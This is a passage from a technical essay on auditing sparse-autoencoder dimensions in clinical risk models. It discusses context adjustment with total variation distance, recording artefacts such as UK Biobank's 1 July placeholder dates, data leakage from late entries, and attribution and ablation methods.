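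When Yeo and colleagues removed the labels and descriptions but kept the variables, time windows and values, GPT-4o's preference shrank to 24 against 23, with three ties. Adding back a summary of how often each dimension fires, its odds ratio and its typical timing, still without a label, made it 31 against 19. So most of the advantage came from the wording, although the clinicians didn't repeat the comparison without labels. Wording also helped the other method. When a language model first grouped the single measurements into concepts for each patient, explanations based on those concepts won 39 to 11.

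The writer had the patient's full table of measurements in every condition, so it could produce a convincing clinical account whatever the dimensions meant. Swapping the labels of dimensions that involve similar variables and repeating the comparison would test this directly. If the judges liked the explanations just as much with the wrong labels, their preference would not be evidence that the original labels were correct.

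## Telling a diagnosis from its context and from recording habits

A dimension can get a misleading name even when its examples are typical and its labeller is careful. Suppose a dimension fires on every diagnosis of acid reflux (K21) and on nothing else. People with reflux have gastritis more often than other people, so a summary that compares the patients on whom the dimension fires with the whole cohort will link it strongly to gastritis. A labeller may then wrongly call it "reflux with gastritis", although it fires on reflux whether or not the patient has gastritis.

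Antal and colleagues designed their UK Biobank atlas around this problem. It is severe for their model because the input consists of diagnosis codes, and each code has its own typical ages, dates and accompanying diseases. To address it, they compare a dimension's patients with other patients who have the same diagnoses.

### The expected context of a dimension

For one dimension, let πₜ be the share of its total activation that falls on diagnosis *t*. Let *B*ₜ(*b*) be the share of all diagnoses *t* in the cohort that come with context *b*, whether or not the dimension fires on them. The context can be an age group, a calendar month or another disease in the patient's history. The expected context is then:

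*Q*(*b*) = Σₜ πₜ *B*ₜ(*b*)

The observed context, *P*(*b*), is the share of the dimension's activation that falls on diagnoses with context *b*.

In an invented example, a dimension has 80% of its activation on reflux and 20% on asthma. Gastritis occurs in 31% of patients with reflux, 10% of patients with asthma and 8% of the whole cohort. The share of gastritis expected from the two diagnoses alone is 0.8 × 31% + 0.2 × 10%, or 26.8%. If the observed share is 27%, gastritis is more than three times as common as in the cohort, but reflux and asthma account for almost all of the difference.

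To see why the formula works, split the observed share by diagnosis. If *P*ₜ(*b*) is the share of the activation on diagnosis *t* that falls in context *b*, then *P*(*b*) = Σₜ πₜ *P*ₜ(*b*), and therefore:

*P*(*b*) − *Q*(*b*) = Σₜ πₜ [*P*ₜ(*b*) − *B*ₜ(*b*)]

Each bracket measures how over- or under-represented context *b* is in the dimension's activation among patients with the same diagnosis. If every bracket is zero, the observed share equals the expected one. The shares can also be equal because positive and negative brackets cancel. For example, if half the activation falls on asthma and half on diabetes, and gastritis is 20 points more common than expected among the asthma patients and 20 points less common among the diabetes patients, the total difference is zero. An auditor should therefore also check the main diagnoses separately.

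The comparison also picks up differences in activation strength, which a rule that only predicts whether a dimension fires would miss. Suppose a quarter of appendicitis patients are under 30, and a dimension fires on every case of appendicitis (K35) and on nothing else, at strength 3 in the patients under 30 and strength 1 in the older ones. The rule "the code is K35" predicts perfectly when the dimension fires. But patients under 30 account for 0.75/(0.75 + 0.75), or 50%, of the activation, compared with the 25% expected from their share of cases.

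### Total variation distance and its correction for chance

Months and age groups have many categories, and Antal and colleagues summarise the differences across all of them with the total variation distance (TVD):

TVD = ½ Σ |*P*(*b*) − *Q*(*b*)|

The sum runs over the categories *b*. TVD is the share of the activation that would have to move to other categories for the observed context to match the expected one. It is 0 when the two match exactly and 1 when they have no categories in common. In the appendicitis example it is ½ × (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.25.

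A dimension that rarely fires has a high TVD just by chance. If all 12 months are equally likely, 20 random firings give an average TVD of about 0.30, and 2,000 give about 0.03. Antal and colleagues calculate this chance level from the binomial distribution, subtract it, and call the result the excess TVD.

A few strong activations can dominate the total, so they need a further adjustment. The effective number of firings is (Σ*w*)²/Σ*w*², where *w* is the activation of each firing. If 10 firings have a strength of 10 and 90 have a strength of 1, the 100 firings count as 190²/1,090, or about 33.

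The correction removes only the average effect of chance, so a dimension with few firings can still exceed a threshold by luck. It also treats firings as independent. This assumption is fairly safe when a dimension fires on one code in UK Biobank, where each participant has each diagnosis at most once. In hospital data, one patient with 40 admissions could be enough to create an apparent context.

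Among the 2,037 dimensions whose best rule is a single event, 12.2% had an excess TVD above 0.10 for some temporal or demographic field, such as age or month, and 17.5% had some accompanying disease whose observed share differed from the expected share by more than five percentage points. The two groups may overlap, so at least 70% of these dimensions exceed neither threshold, and the plain name of the code is probably adequate for them. For the rest, a name based on the rule alone would omit a pattern in timing, demographics or accompanying diseases.

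However, a dimension that carries extra context isn't necessarily a concept. Antal and colleagues took each dimension's largest excess TVD across the temporal and demographic fields. The median was 0.214 for the SAE and 0.435 for random directions in the hidden state. A random direction mixes age, date and disease, so it can easily have higher values for one kind of patient.

### Reflux, asthma, appendicitis and psoriasis

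The reflux dimension L1F68 has far more extra context than most. Nearly all its activation falls on the reflux code (K21), and 99.6% falls on patients who also have gastritis or duodenitis (K29). The ordinary association between the two diseases would produce a share of only 31.2%. The dimension fires on 31.0% of reflux diagnoses, almost exactly the proportion with K29, so it seems to fire on nearly every reflux patient with K29 and hardly any without.

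Edits to the records support this. When Antal and colleagues added an earlier K29 diagnosis to 128 records, the dimension switched on in 98.4% of them. When they deleted an earlier K29 diagnosis from the 42 records where they could, the dimension switched off in about 41.

In the other 86 records chosen for deletion, K29 presumably came after the reflux diagnosis. It could still affect the hidden state because the model processes histories in both directions. So the dimension might have been inactive on the day of the reflux diagnosis in up to two thirds of the sampled records. "Reflux with gastritis" is a good name for what the dimension detects in a finished history, but little of that information would be available to a risk score calculated on that day.

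The spring asthma dimension has 94.3% of its activation on asthma (J45), and a larger share of its activation falls in April and May than is usual for asthma diagnoses. The edits described earlier showed that its activation does depend on spring, but only partly. Antal and colleagues' baseline for this comparison includes self-reported diagnoses, many of which have a placeholder date in July. A dimension that merely failed to fire on those would appear more active than the baseline in every month except July. The concentration in April and May suggests that the placeholder dates don't fully explain the pattern.

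Almost all of the appendicitis dimension's activation is on diagnoses before age 30, with a little between 30 and 34 and none later. Changing the patient's age reliably switched the dimension on and off, so the name "appendicitis in young people" is well supported.

The psoriasis dimension has 99.9% of its activation on psoriasis (L40). Patients with more activation also tend to carry certain genetic variants near HLA-C, a region with a known link to the disease. The model received no genetic data, but any detector of psoriasis would show such an association. Comparing these patients with other psoriasis patients would help show whether the dimension picks out a genetic subgroup, which Antal and colleagues leave open. For many of the genetic associations in their atlas, the average number of copies of a variant was close to what the diagnoses alone would predict.

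Antal and colleagues chose these dimensions as illustrations, so the typical dimension is probably less clear-cut. They also found that adding the asthma, reflux and appendicitis directions to the hidden state raised the model's scores for those diagnoses. This is evidence about how the dimensions affect the model's output rather than what they mean.

### The 1 July dimension

L0F3484, the dimension that fires on self-reported diagnoses, also looks seasonal because its activation is strongly concentrated on 1 July. These dates come from interviews in which participants told a nurse which illnesses a doctor had diagnosed and gave either the year or their age at the time. According to UK Biobank's *First Occurrence of Health Outcomes Defined by 3-character ICD10 code* (2019), a year is converted to its midpoint, so 1970 becomes 1970.5. The software then converts this number to a date at the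 start of July.

Moving events off this date stops the dimension from firing, as described earlier. When Antal and colleagues moved other events to 1 July, the dimension fired on 90.6% of them. A clinician who saw only the calendar pattern might look for a summer illness that doesn't exist.

The placeholder can also reverse the order of two diagnoses from the same year. For example, an illness that began in November 1970 gets a date four months too early. UK Biobank's field for these dates has 1,376,236 entries from 397,076 participants, although earlier hospital or primary care dates replace some of them in the diagnosis histories.

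Removing this one dimension wouldn't deal with all the imputed dates. For participants who gave an age, UK Biobank uses the midpoint of that year of life, about six months after a birthday. Those dates are spread across the year, but the model also receives each participant's month of birth, so another dimension could detect diagnoses dated about six months after that month.

Ordinary data cleaning catches only implausible placeholder dates. In UK Biobank's primary care data, for example, 2 February 1902 stands for an event on the participant's date of birth. Antal and colleagues dropped events dated more than 90 days before birth, which would remove this placeholder. Cleaning would miss a placeholder such as 1 July 1970 because it is a plausible date.

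### A checklist of recording artefacts

Recording habits other than imputing dates can also become dimensions. The table lists six artefacts, each with a test that an auditor can run on a suspect dimension.

| Artefact | How it arises | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed dates | Software fills in a missing day or month | Move events onto and off the placeholder date, and rerun the model |
| Data source | Hospitals, family doctors and patients report different diseases | Compare activation on the same diagnosis across sources, using only patients who have every source |
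| Coding era | A new code list or coding rule takes effect | Compare patients with similar test results before and after the change |
| Test ordering | Staff test worrying patients more often and at unusual hours | Make the result normal but keep the test, then restore the result and change the hour |
| Note templates | Software or departments insert standard text | Delete the template from notes that have it, and insert it into notes that don't |
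| Late entries | Staff enter codes or notes once they know the outcome | Keep only items stored before the time of prediction, and rerun the model |

**Data source.** Delphi-2M, the disease-forecasting model that inspired the one in the atlas, learned patterns of this kind from the same cohort. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* reports that the model's predicted rates for diseases found only in hospital records are, on average, ten times higher for people who already have another hospital record. For septicaemia, a severe infection that hospitals diagnose in 93% of cases, the predicted rate is eight times higher. Some of the increase reflects real risk, because people who have been in hospital are sicker. But some participants have no hospital data for certain periods, and the model also learned from those gaps.

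Primary care data are even less complete. In 2019, UK Biobank had them for only about 45% of participants. If the hospital and the family doctor give a diagnosis the same date, UK Biobank labels the family doctor as the source, using a ranking that it describes as arbitrary. A dimension that seems to separate "hospital asthma" from "family-doctor asthma" may therefore partly reflect that ranking.

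American hospitals switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 in October 2015. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) grouped the codes from 239,246 MIMIC-IV admissions into broad chapters shared by both versions. They trained mortality models on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested each model on all 12 years. The models generally worked better on years from the same side of the switch as their training year, even though the death rate was stable. Merging codes into chapters therefore hadn't removed the difference between the two coding periods.

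MIMIC-IV gives only a three-year window for each admission, and the assigned years can be off by one, so the break appears around 2014 rather than 2015. Fernández-Narro and colleagues got the same main results with the original three-year groups, and an auditor of a MIMIC-IV model should probably use those groups too. New codes cause a similar problem. *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation*, a practical guide, gives the example of the COVID-19 code introduced in 2020. A dimension that depends on that code can't fire on earlier records, whatever illnesses the patients had.

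**Test ordering.** *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a review, reports that the hour at which staff order a laboratory test predicts death, in some cases better than the result does. Hospitals collect routine samples early in the morning, so a sample at another hour often means that somebody was worried about the patient. The review also describes a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients. Later work traced at least part of this rhythm to more frequent sampling of sicker patients, though researchers had first attributed it to biology. A dimension for "high glucose overnight" could also reflect this sampling pattern.

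Tests done shortly before a diagnosis may also be part of the investigation that leads to it. Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026), in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, predicted new diagnoses from the laboratory results of 3,905 cancer patients. When they repeated the evaluation without events recorded in the first 90 days after the last result, the AUROC for death hardly changed (0.697 to 0.696), but the AUROC for bacterial infections fell by 0.062.

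An auditor can check in the same way whether a dimension still predicts a diagnosis several months ahead. But longer gaps leave fewer cases: with a gap of 180 days, Lübberstedt and colleagues kept only 41% to 51% of the positive cases for several outcomes. A dimension that passes this check may still reflect what doctors order, because they may monitor a patient closely for months if they are concerned.

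The note-template separators and boilerplate that worry Mu and Chen are easy to test because an auditor can add or delete them without changing any clinical fact. The inserted text must have no clinical content, though. Even a blank palliative-care template, for example, gives the model information about the patient.

Codes entered after the outcome can predict it very strongly, as Ramadan and colleagues showed with mortality models trained on discharge codes. In their logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the predicted odds of death by about 220, and one for palliative care by about 98. "Do not resuscitate" was the most important code in one of their two other classifiers and the second most important in the other. A dimension for any of these codes would be easy to name, and a clinician would find its link with death sensible. But a score that relied on it would be useless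 on the day of admission, because the code would not have been entered yet.

Ramadan and colleagues recommend selecting data by the time the record system stored each item, because other timestamps often show when care took place rather than when it was recorded. *TWICE* (2026), a study of an intensive-care model, measures how much this matters for notes. Its data date each note by the time of service, which for 10.15% of notes is before the note was created. Moving all of them to their filing time barely changed a simpler comparison model's average AUROC over 44 tasks (0.8444 to 0.8434). However, the note tokens give only the type of note, and the full text could leak much more.

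Summary fields can leak as well. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) corrects an earlier version of an intensive care mortality model whose input included the total length of the stay, which nobody knows until the patient leaves. A dimension that tracked this field might get the name "long, complicated stay", which would not reveal the error. The corrected version also leaves out diagnosis codes because they have no timestamps.

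*From Sentiment to Signal* recommends checking that each clinical note was written before the time of prediction. It also recommends repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each admission, since notes from that period may mention comfort care or family meetings after staff have given up hope of recovery. This cut can also remove real signs of deterioration. If a dimension stops firing after the cut, the auditor has to read some of the removed notes to find out which kind of text activated it. A short observation window, such as the first 48 hours of a stay, used in one of the FlatASCEND analyses, avoids many late entries but not all.

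### What the adjustment leaves confounded

The expected context accounts for which diagnoses a dimension fires on, but not for other differences between patients with the same diagnosis. Suppose half of all reflux diagnoses come from hospitals, where 45% of the patients also have a gastritis code, and half come from family doctors, where 17% do. The expected share of patients with a gastritis code is then 31%. A dimension that fires on every hospital diagnosis of reflux and nothing else will have an observed share of 45%, so it will seem to respond to gastritis when it depends on the source of the diagnosis.

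Calculating the expected share from hospital diagnoses only gives 45% and removes the apparent preference. An auditor can also restrict the comparison by age, year or the number of diagnoses in the record. But each additional variable makes the comparison groups smaller, and the method works only for variables in the data. UK Biobank's histories of first diagnoses contain little about severity or treatment, so an auditor can't use them to compare equally ill reflux patients.

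Even the reflux dimension has this weakness. Doctors often find gastritis by endoscopy, a camera examination of the stomach, which they may order because of severe reflux. "Reflux with gastritis" could therefore partly mean "reflux investigated by endoscopy". Adding the gastritis code K29 to a record shows that the dimension responds to the code, but not which meaning it reflects, because the code may be the only trace of an endoscopy in the model's input. A dataset with procedure codes would allow a direct test, since researchers could take reflux patients who had an endoscopy and compare those with and without gastritis.

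Some entries in the atlas also lack the adjustment for diagnosis. For certain patient-level fields, Antal and colleagues use the whole cohort as the comparison group, and they warn against reading those associations as adjusted. Readers of any such catalogue should check which comparison group was used for each number.

### When an artefact carries real information about care

A dimension that follows a recording habit can still carry information about a patient's health, so discarding every such dimension would be a mistake. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients with life-threatening illness had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. The number of entries is therefore a rough measure of severity. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018),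 in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied 272 types of laboratory test and similarly concluded that the processes of care can provide insight into patients' health if researchers model them explicitly.

The 1 July dimension may carry a little information even though the date is false. It marks illnesses for which UK Biobank found no earlier hospital or primary care entry. Many of these illnesses are probably old or mild, so the patients who have them may differ from others with the same diagnosis.

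Mu and Chen acknowledge that artefacts and workflow-related features may contain valid clinical information, or information linked to demographic groups, and recommend expert review before clinical use. Reviewers should consider when the information becomes available and whether its meaning is likely to last. A blood test at three in the morning reflects a judgement staff have already made, so a risk score can legitimately use the test's timing. But if the hospital starts testing every patient overnight, the timing will no longer indicate danger, and the model will still raise the score. An auditor can check for this problem in advance by comparing wards where overnight tests are routine with wards where they are rare.

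## Tracing a concept to the risk score

An auditor who has found a dimension for overnight blood tests still has to find out whether the risk score depends on it. Three questions are easy to confuse: whether patients on whom the dimension fires die more often than others, whether it contributes to the score (meaning that part of the score's total comes from its decoder direction), and whether the score changes when someone alters the dimension and reruns the model. Only the last two are about the model, since a dimension can be associated with death among patients even if it has no effect on the score.

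### Association with death

Yeo and colleagues tested the 479 dimensions of one intensive-care dictionary that were active in more than 1% of stays. For each dimension, they compared the odds of death between stays where it was active and stays where it was not. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio excluded 1 for 385 dimensions (80%). Of these, 223 were associated with higher mortality and 162 with lower. If no dimension were related to death, about 24 intervals would have excluded 1 by chance, so most of these associations are probably real.

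The SAE encodes hidden states, and the odds ratios relate its activations to the patients' actual deaths, so none of this involves the risk score. Replacing the weights in the model's final layer with random numbers would make the score useless but leave all 385 associations unchanged.

Very sick patients have many abnormal findings at once, so a dimension can be associated with death just because it is active alongside other dimensions. For example, the dimension that Yeo and colleagues label severe metabolic acidosis has an odds ratio of 5.50. One of its three main variables is a type of insulin, which they suggest may reflect diabetic patients in the group rather than acidosis. An auditor can't tell from the odds ratio whether the score depends on the acidosis, the insulin or neither.

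### Contributions when the score is a weighted sum

Suppose the model computes the score *s* as a weighted sum of the pooled hidden state *h*, with weights *w* and a constant *c*. The SAE splits *h* into a constant vector *b*, a part for each active dimension, and a remainder *r* that it fails to rebuild. Substituting these parts into the score gives:

*s* = *c* + *w* · *h* = (*c* + *w* · *b*) + *z*₁(*w* · *d*₁) + … + *z*ₘ(*w* · *d*ₘ) + *w* · *r*

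The contribution of dimension *j* is therefore *z*ⱼ(*w* · *d*ⱼ), its activation times the dot product of the score weights and its decoder direction. If the model averages its token vectors, *z*ⱼ is the dimension's average activation over the tokens. When the score is a weighted sum, removing the dimension's part of *h* lowers the score by exactly this contribution.

A dimension can have a large activation and contribute nothing to the risk score. If the score weights are (0.5, −0.25), any decoder direction proportional to (1, 2) has a dot product of zero with them, because 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Such a dimension could activate for every patient who dies and still have no effect on the score.

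Even with the same weights, a concept's contribution depends on the dictionary. The SAE could describe the hidden state from the earlier example, (1.2, 1.6), as one joint cardiorenal pattern or as kidney failure plus heart failure.

| Description | Contributions to the score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pattern, activation 2 | 2 × 0.1 = +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Kidney failure, activation 1.2; heart failure, activation 1.6 | 1.2 × 0.5 = +0.6; 1.6 × (−0.25) = −0.4 | +0.2 |

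The score is the same with both dictionaries, but the audits would differ. An auditor would report a small, unremarkable increase in risk with the first dictionary, but would report with the second that heart failure lowers the predicted risk of death, which would alarm a cardiologist. If the constant *c* is −2, the patient's predicted risk is 14%. Removing the heart failure dimension raises it to 20%, while removing the joint pattern lowers it to 12%.

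The arithmetic in both audits is correct. But if the heart failure dimension almost never fires without the kidney failure dimension, its contribution of −0.4 may only be a correction to the other's +0.6. An auditor can check this by looking for patients for whom only the heart failure dimension fires. If there are none, the auditor should report the two contributions together.

A contribution also depends on the baseline, which in the formula is an activation of zero. Suppose a dimension adds 0.5 to the score per unit of activation, and its activation is 2.1 in this patient and 2.0 in the average patient. Its contribution is +1.05, which could put it at the top of the list, but it adds only 0.05 to the difference between this patient's score and the average. To explain why one patient has a higher score than others, the auditor should subtract the average activation from the patient's before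 calculating the contribution.

### Decoder folding and treatment-resistant depression

Antal and colleagues applied this algebra to a classifier for treatment-resistant depression. Participants needed a diagnosis of depression or a related mood disorder, no diagnosis of bipolar disorder, psychosis or substance misuse, and at least one antidepressant course lasting six weeks or more. They counted as treatment-resistant if they had switched drugs at least twice between such courses, with gaps of at most 14 weeks. Of the 14,905 participants, 968 met this definition. Because the label is based on prescriptions, it would also include someone who made these switches because of side effects.

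The classifier was a logistic regression on eight vectors per participant, four from each layer of the UK Biobank model. In each layer, three vectors were the SAE's reconstructions of the hidden states at the markers for the start of the sequence, the end of the sequence and the date of birth. The fourth was the average reconstruction over the participant's diagnoses. Antal and colleagues took the dot product of the fitted weights for each vector with every decoder direction, which gave a coefficient for each of the 4,096 SAE dimensions in each vector, or 32,768 in all. This method, which they call decoder folding, doesn't require training a second classifier. The scores computed from these coefficients matched the original classifier's scores to within 0.00001 for every participant.

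This classifier leaves no remainder *w* · *r* because it was fitted to the rebuilt states from the start. An auditor of an existing risk model can't do this and has to report the remainder.

The coefficients also can't vary independently. In the cardiorenal example, the joint direction is 0.6 times the kidney direction plus 0.8 times the heart direction, so its coefficient must be 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.25, or 0.1, whatever the joint pattern means for patients. In the depression classifier, 2,048 weights determine all 32,768 coefficients. A dimension can therefore get a large coefficient just because its decoder direction is close to that of a dimension that predicts the outcome.

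The classifier is weak. The table gives results on 2,980 held-out participants, with 95% intervals for average precision in the main comparison. Average precision is the mean of the precision values at each positive participant's place in the ranking. A random ranking would score about 0.062.

| Inputs | Average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 0.069 | 0.536 |
| Engineered history | 0.111 (0.085–0.154) | 0.625 |
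| Rebuilt hidden states, folded into SAE coefficients | 0.124 (0.093–0.170) | 0.643 |
| Original hidden states | 0.127 | 0.655 |
| Fine-tuned neural network | 0.135 | 0.678 |

The engineered history contains the participant's diagnoses and demographics, along with summaries such as the sources of the diagnoses and the gaps between diagnoses. The SAE version did slightly better, but the intervals overlap heavily, and the interval for the paired difference in average precision runs from −0.013 to +0.040. All the models also had the complete diagnosis history, including diagnoses made after the drug switches, so these figures don't measure how well the models could predict resistance in advance.

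Correlated dimensions make a list of coefficients hard to read. If two dimensions always fire together with coefficients of +0.50 and −0.45, both look important, but together they add almost nothing. Antal and colleagues therefore screened the coefficients in four steps:

1. They refitted the classifier on 200 resampled training sets and ranked the inputs by the size of their median coefficient, measured per standard deviation of the input.
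2. They grouped inputs whose activations had a correlation of at least 0.80 in either direction, including chains of such pairs.
3. They kept a group only if its top input had the same sign in at least 95% of the refits and the group's pattern of contributions was similar in at least 90%.
4. They dropped groups whose members mostly cancelled each other, or which the rest of the score mostly cancelled.

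To test for cancellation within a group, they divided the variance of the group's total contribution by the sum of the variances of its members' contributions, and required a ratio of at least 0.25. Two inputs with contributions of *x* and −0.8*x* have a ratio of 0.04/1.64, or about 0.02, and fail. To test for cancellation by the rest of the score, they measured how much the full score changes, on average, when the group's contribution rises by one unit, and required a change of at least 0.50. The table shows the top input of each of the first ten groups that passed, with the average change in the full score in the last column.

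| Suggested meaning | Coefficient | Inputs in group | Change in full score per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of diagnoses weighted towards skin and eye infections | +0.072 | 1 | 5.4 |
| Anxiety | +0.069 | 3 | 1.0 |
| Diagnoses recorded mostly in primary care | −0.057 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Lower respiratory infection | +0.054 | 7 | 4.7 |
| Events dated 1997–2005 | +0.050 | 1 | 2.1 |
| Mix of diagnoses weighted towards skin and airways | −0.047 | 1 | 6.8 |
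| Pain and multiple diseases | +0.039 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Back pain | +0.037 | 6 | 2.8 |
| Anxiety with other psychiatric or cognitive diagnoses | +0.034 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Obesity | +0.030 | 6 | 1.6 |

The coefficients are small, and the largest multiplies the odds by about 1.07 for each standard deviation. The last column shows how much the score rises, on average, when a group's contribution rises by one unit. For anxiety the value is 1.0, so the rest of the score neither adds to the group's contribution nor offsets it on average. The skin and eye infections have the top coefficient, but their value is 5.4, so most of the increase comes from other terms that rise with their contribution. The obesity group has a variance ratio of 4.0, so its total contribution varies at least twice as much between participants as that of the one input in the table, and its place at the bottom understates its contribution.

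At least two of the ten inputs concern how the data were recorded. One tracks diagnoses that come mostly from primary care, and the other tracks event dates. My best guess is that the dates matter because people with diagnoses from 1997 to 2005 have had more years in which to switch drugs twice. If so, the classifier partly measures the length of the record, and a clinician who saw only the anxiety and back pain entries would miss this. The list is fairly robust to the screening rules. Changing one threshold at a time left all ten inputs in place, except that either loosening or tightening the rule on agreement between refits left eight.

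### Gradients for non-linear models

Most risk models do more than take a weighted sum of the hidden state. Even when the last step is a weighted sum, as in Mu and Chen's discharge-note models, the model may combine chunks of text using learned weights that depend on the text. A dimension's effect on the risk score then depends on the rest of the record, so no single coefficient describes it.

The exact effect of a dimension on one patient is the drop in the score when its part disappears from every token. If *F* is the rest of the model, *h* now stands for all the token states, and *z*ₜⱼ is the activation on token *t*, the effect is:

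Δ*s*ⱼ = *F*(*h*) − *F*(*h* with *z*ₜⱼ*d*ⱼ subtracted from each token *t*)

Computing this for 8,192 dimensions would take thousands of runs of the model per note. Mu and Chen approximate it with the gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as each token's hidden state moves. Removing a small fraction ε of the dimension lowers the score by about ε times the sum of *z*ₜⱼ(∇ₜ*s* · *d*ⱼ) over the tokens, where ∇ₜ*s* is the gradient at token *t*. Assuming that the rate stays the same all the way to ε = 1 gives:

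*A*ⱼ = Σₜ *z*ₜⱼ(∇ₜ*s* · *d*ⱼ)

When the score is a weighted sum of the average token state, this reduces to the linear formula. One forward and one backward pass give *A*ⱼ for every dimension. Computing it for the 7,568 notes in the MIMIC-IV test set took about six minutes on one graphics processor.

The assumption of a constant rate fails when the model saturates. Suppose two dimensions for sepsis each add 1.5 units of evidence, and a later layer caps the total at 2. With 3 units present, a small change in either dimension has no effect on the score, so the gradient gives both an attribution of zero. But removing one dimension lowers the score by 0.5, and removing both lowers it by 2. Adding up the exact effects of removing each dimension separately therefore gives 1, only half of their joint effect.

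Mu and Chen checked the approximation on 30 notes, using about 180 dimensions per note that had either high activations or high attributions. The rank correlation between *A*ⱼ and the exact effect averaged 0.976, and the ordinary correlation was 0.935. The relative error was 0.38, so the gradient is much better at ranking the dimensions than at estimating the size of their effects. It makes sense to use the gradient to shortlist the top 50 or so dimensions and then compute their exact effects, which takes only about 50 more runs per note.

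The check excluded notes with a predicted risk below 5% or above 95%, where I expect saturation to cause the most problems. It also covers only one set of results. Errors could well be larger for SAEs attached at earlier layers, because more of the model comes after them.

The largest effects in the main table of Mu and Chen, averaged over the notes on which each dimension was active, are −0.29 for walking independently and +0.18 for palliative care, which multiply the odds of death by about 0.75 and 1.20. The table also includes acute kidney failure, which is reassuring because a clinician would expect it to raise the risk, but its effect of +0.02 changes the odds by only 2%, so the model hardly uses that dimension. A soft, non-tender abdomen has an effect of +0.21, although it is a normal finding. It may offset another dimension, as heart failure did in the linear example.

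Averaging over patients can also give the wrong sign for a dimension's contribution to the score. Suppose a dimension has an activation of 3 in half the patients and 1 in the other half. Each unit of activation lowers the score by 0.1 in the first group and raises it by 0.2 in the second. Multiplying the average activation by the average rate gives 2 × 0.05, or +0.10, but the true average contribution is (−0.3 + 0.2)/2, or −0.05. The difference is the covariance between activation and rate. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind, that the attribution of an ablation equals a term for the mean activation plus a covariance that can have either sign. A dimension that is more active in patients who die can therefore lower the score on average.

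The gradient can also flow through a sparse network without changing the model's predictions. *INTERVenE* (2026), a study of short-term medical event prediction, uses sparse transcoders, which imitate the computation inside a layer instead of rebuilding a hidden state. The method adds the transcoder's output to the model and subtracts the same value, so the risk score stays bit-for-bit identical, but gradients are computed only through the added copy. The transcoders reproduce about 97% of the variance in the layer's output. The attributions cover only what passes through the transcoders and, according to the study, don't fully explain a prediction.

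### Removing only the dimension's own part

To measure the exact effect of a suspect dimension, the auditor must choose a replacement for the original hidden state. One option is to rebuild the state with the SAE, leaving out that dimension, but this also removes everything the SAE fails to rebuild. Suppose a patient's score is −1.00, the full rebuilt state gives −1.30, and the dimension contributes 0.05. Rebuilding the state without the dimension gives −1.35, which is 0.35 below the original score. That drop is seven times the dimension's real effect.

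Sainsbury and colleagues avoid this by starting from the original state and subtracting only the dimension's own part:

*h*′ = *h* − *z*ⱼ*d*ⱼ

In the example, the score becomes −1.05. Anything the SAE didn't capture stays in place, so the model's output doesn't change when the auditor removes nothing. In FlatASCEND, this reduced the noise in an estimated odds ratio from ±0.43 to ±0.005, a factor of about 86.

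If the score is a weighted sum, the auditor could also compare two rebuilt states, one with the dimension and one without, and get the right answer because the reconstruction errors cancel. In a non-linear model, these errors may not cancel because the later layers process states that differ from the patient's real ones.

Some systems avoid the problem by design. In *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026), the part of the model that predicts diagnoses takes the sparse activations directly, so setting one to zero requires no rebuilding. The study does this for each patient's three most active dimensions and records how the probability of every ICD-10-CM code changes. But the most active dimensions aren't necessarily the most influential, as the zero dot product in the linear example shows.

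The auditor also has to remove the dimension at the same tokens used to score it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* includes the case where the score uses activations at some tokens and the ablation edits only others, so the score misses the whole effect. For example, an auditor who measures a dimension only at the last token of a record learns nothing about what it does at the creatinine results.

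Removing any vector from the hidden state is likely to change the score a little, so a change after ablation doesn't show that the named concept matters. The auditor needs to remove other dimensions as a control. These should fire about as often and as strongly as the target, because removing a dimension that doesn't fire for these patients leaves the score unchanged and makes any target look important by comparison.

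Yeo and colleagues trained a small network to pick, for each patient, the 64 time windows that best reproduce the model's prediction. They then removed the selected concepts either in order of importance or in random order. Removing 26 concepts shifted the predicted risk by an average of 0.170 in order of importance and 0.099 in random order. This is a fairly demanding control because the random removals came from concepts the network had already selected, so the gap shows that its ranking is informative. They measured the shifts from the original prediction after rebuilding the hidden state, so both figures also include the SAE's reconstruction error. The result applies to groups of concepts and doesn't establish the effect of any single one.

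### The warfarin experiments

Sainsbury and colleagues tried to show that particular dimensions carry a known drug effect. The INR, the blood test for monitoring warfarin, should rise after a patient starts the drug. In the companion paper, FlatASCEND reproduced this effect when it generated continuations of patients' records. The INR rose by 0.052 more with warfarin than without it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

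They selected dimensions that activate on high INR results, suppressed them, and repeated the simulation with 200 patients and 200 generated records per arm. If the model's link between warfarin and the INR depends on these dimensions, the effect should shrink, giving a negative change. For comparison, they also suppressed 10 to 20 random sets of dimensions of the same size.

| Experiment | Change with INR dimensions | Mean change with random sets | Range with random sets |
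|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6, full reconstruction | +0.034 | +0.011 | −0.09 to +0.09 |
| Layer 6, own part only | −0.010 | +0.037 | −0.01 to +0.04 |
| Layer 9, own part only | −0.039 | −0.022 | −0.06 to +0.01 |
| Layer 9, scaled down with a strength of 5 | −0.140 | −0.055 | −0.14 to +0.02 |

No targeted change fell outside the random range, and Sainsbury and colleagues call the results suggestive but not significant. They point out that the targeted change was 1.8 to 3.1 times the random average in three of the four experiments. I find this less encouraging than it sounds because the highest ratio, 3.1, comes from the first experiment, where suppressing the INR dimensions made the warfarin effect larger, the opposite of the prediction.

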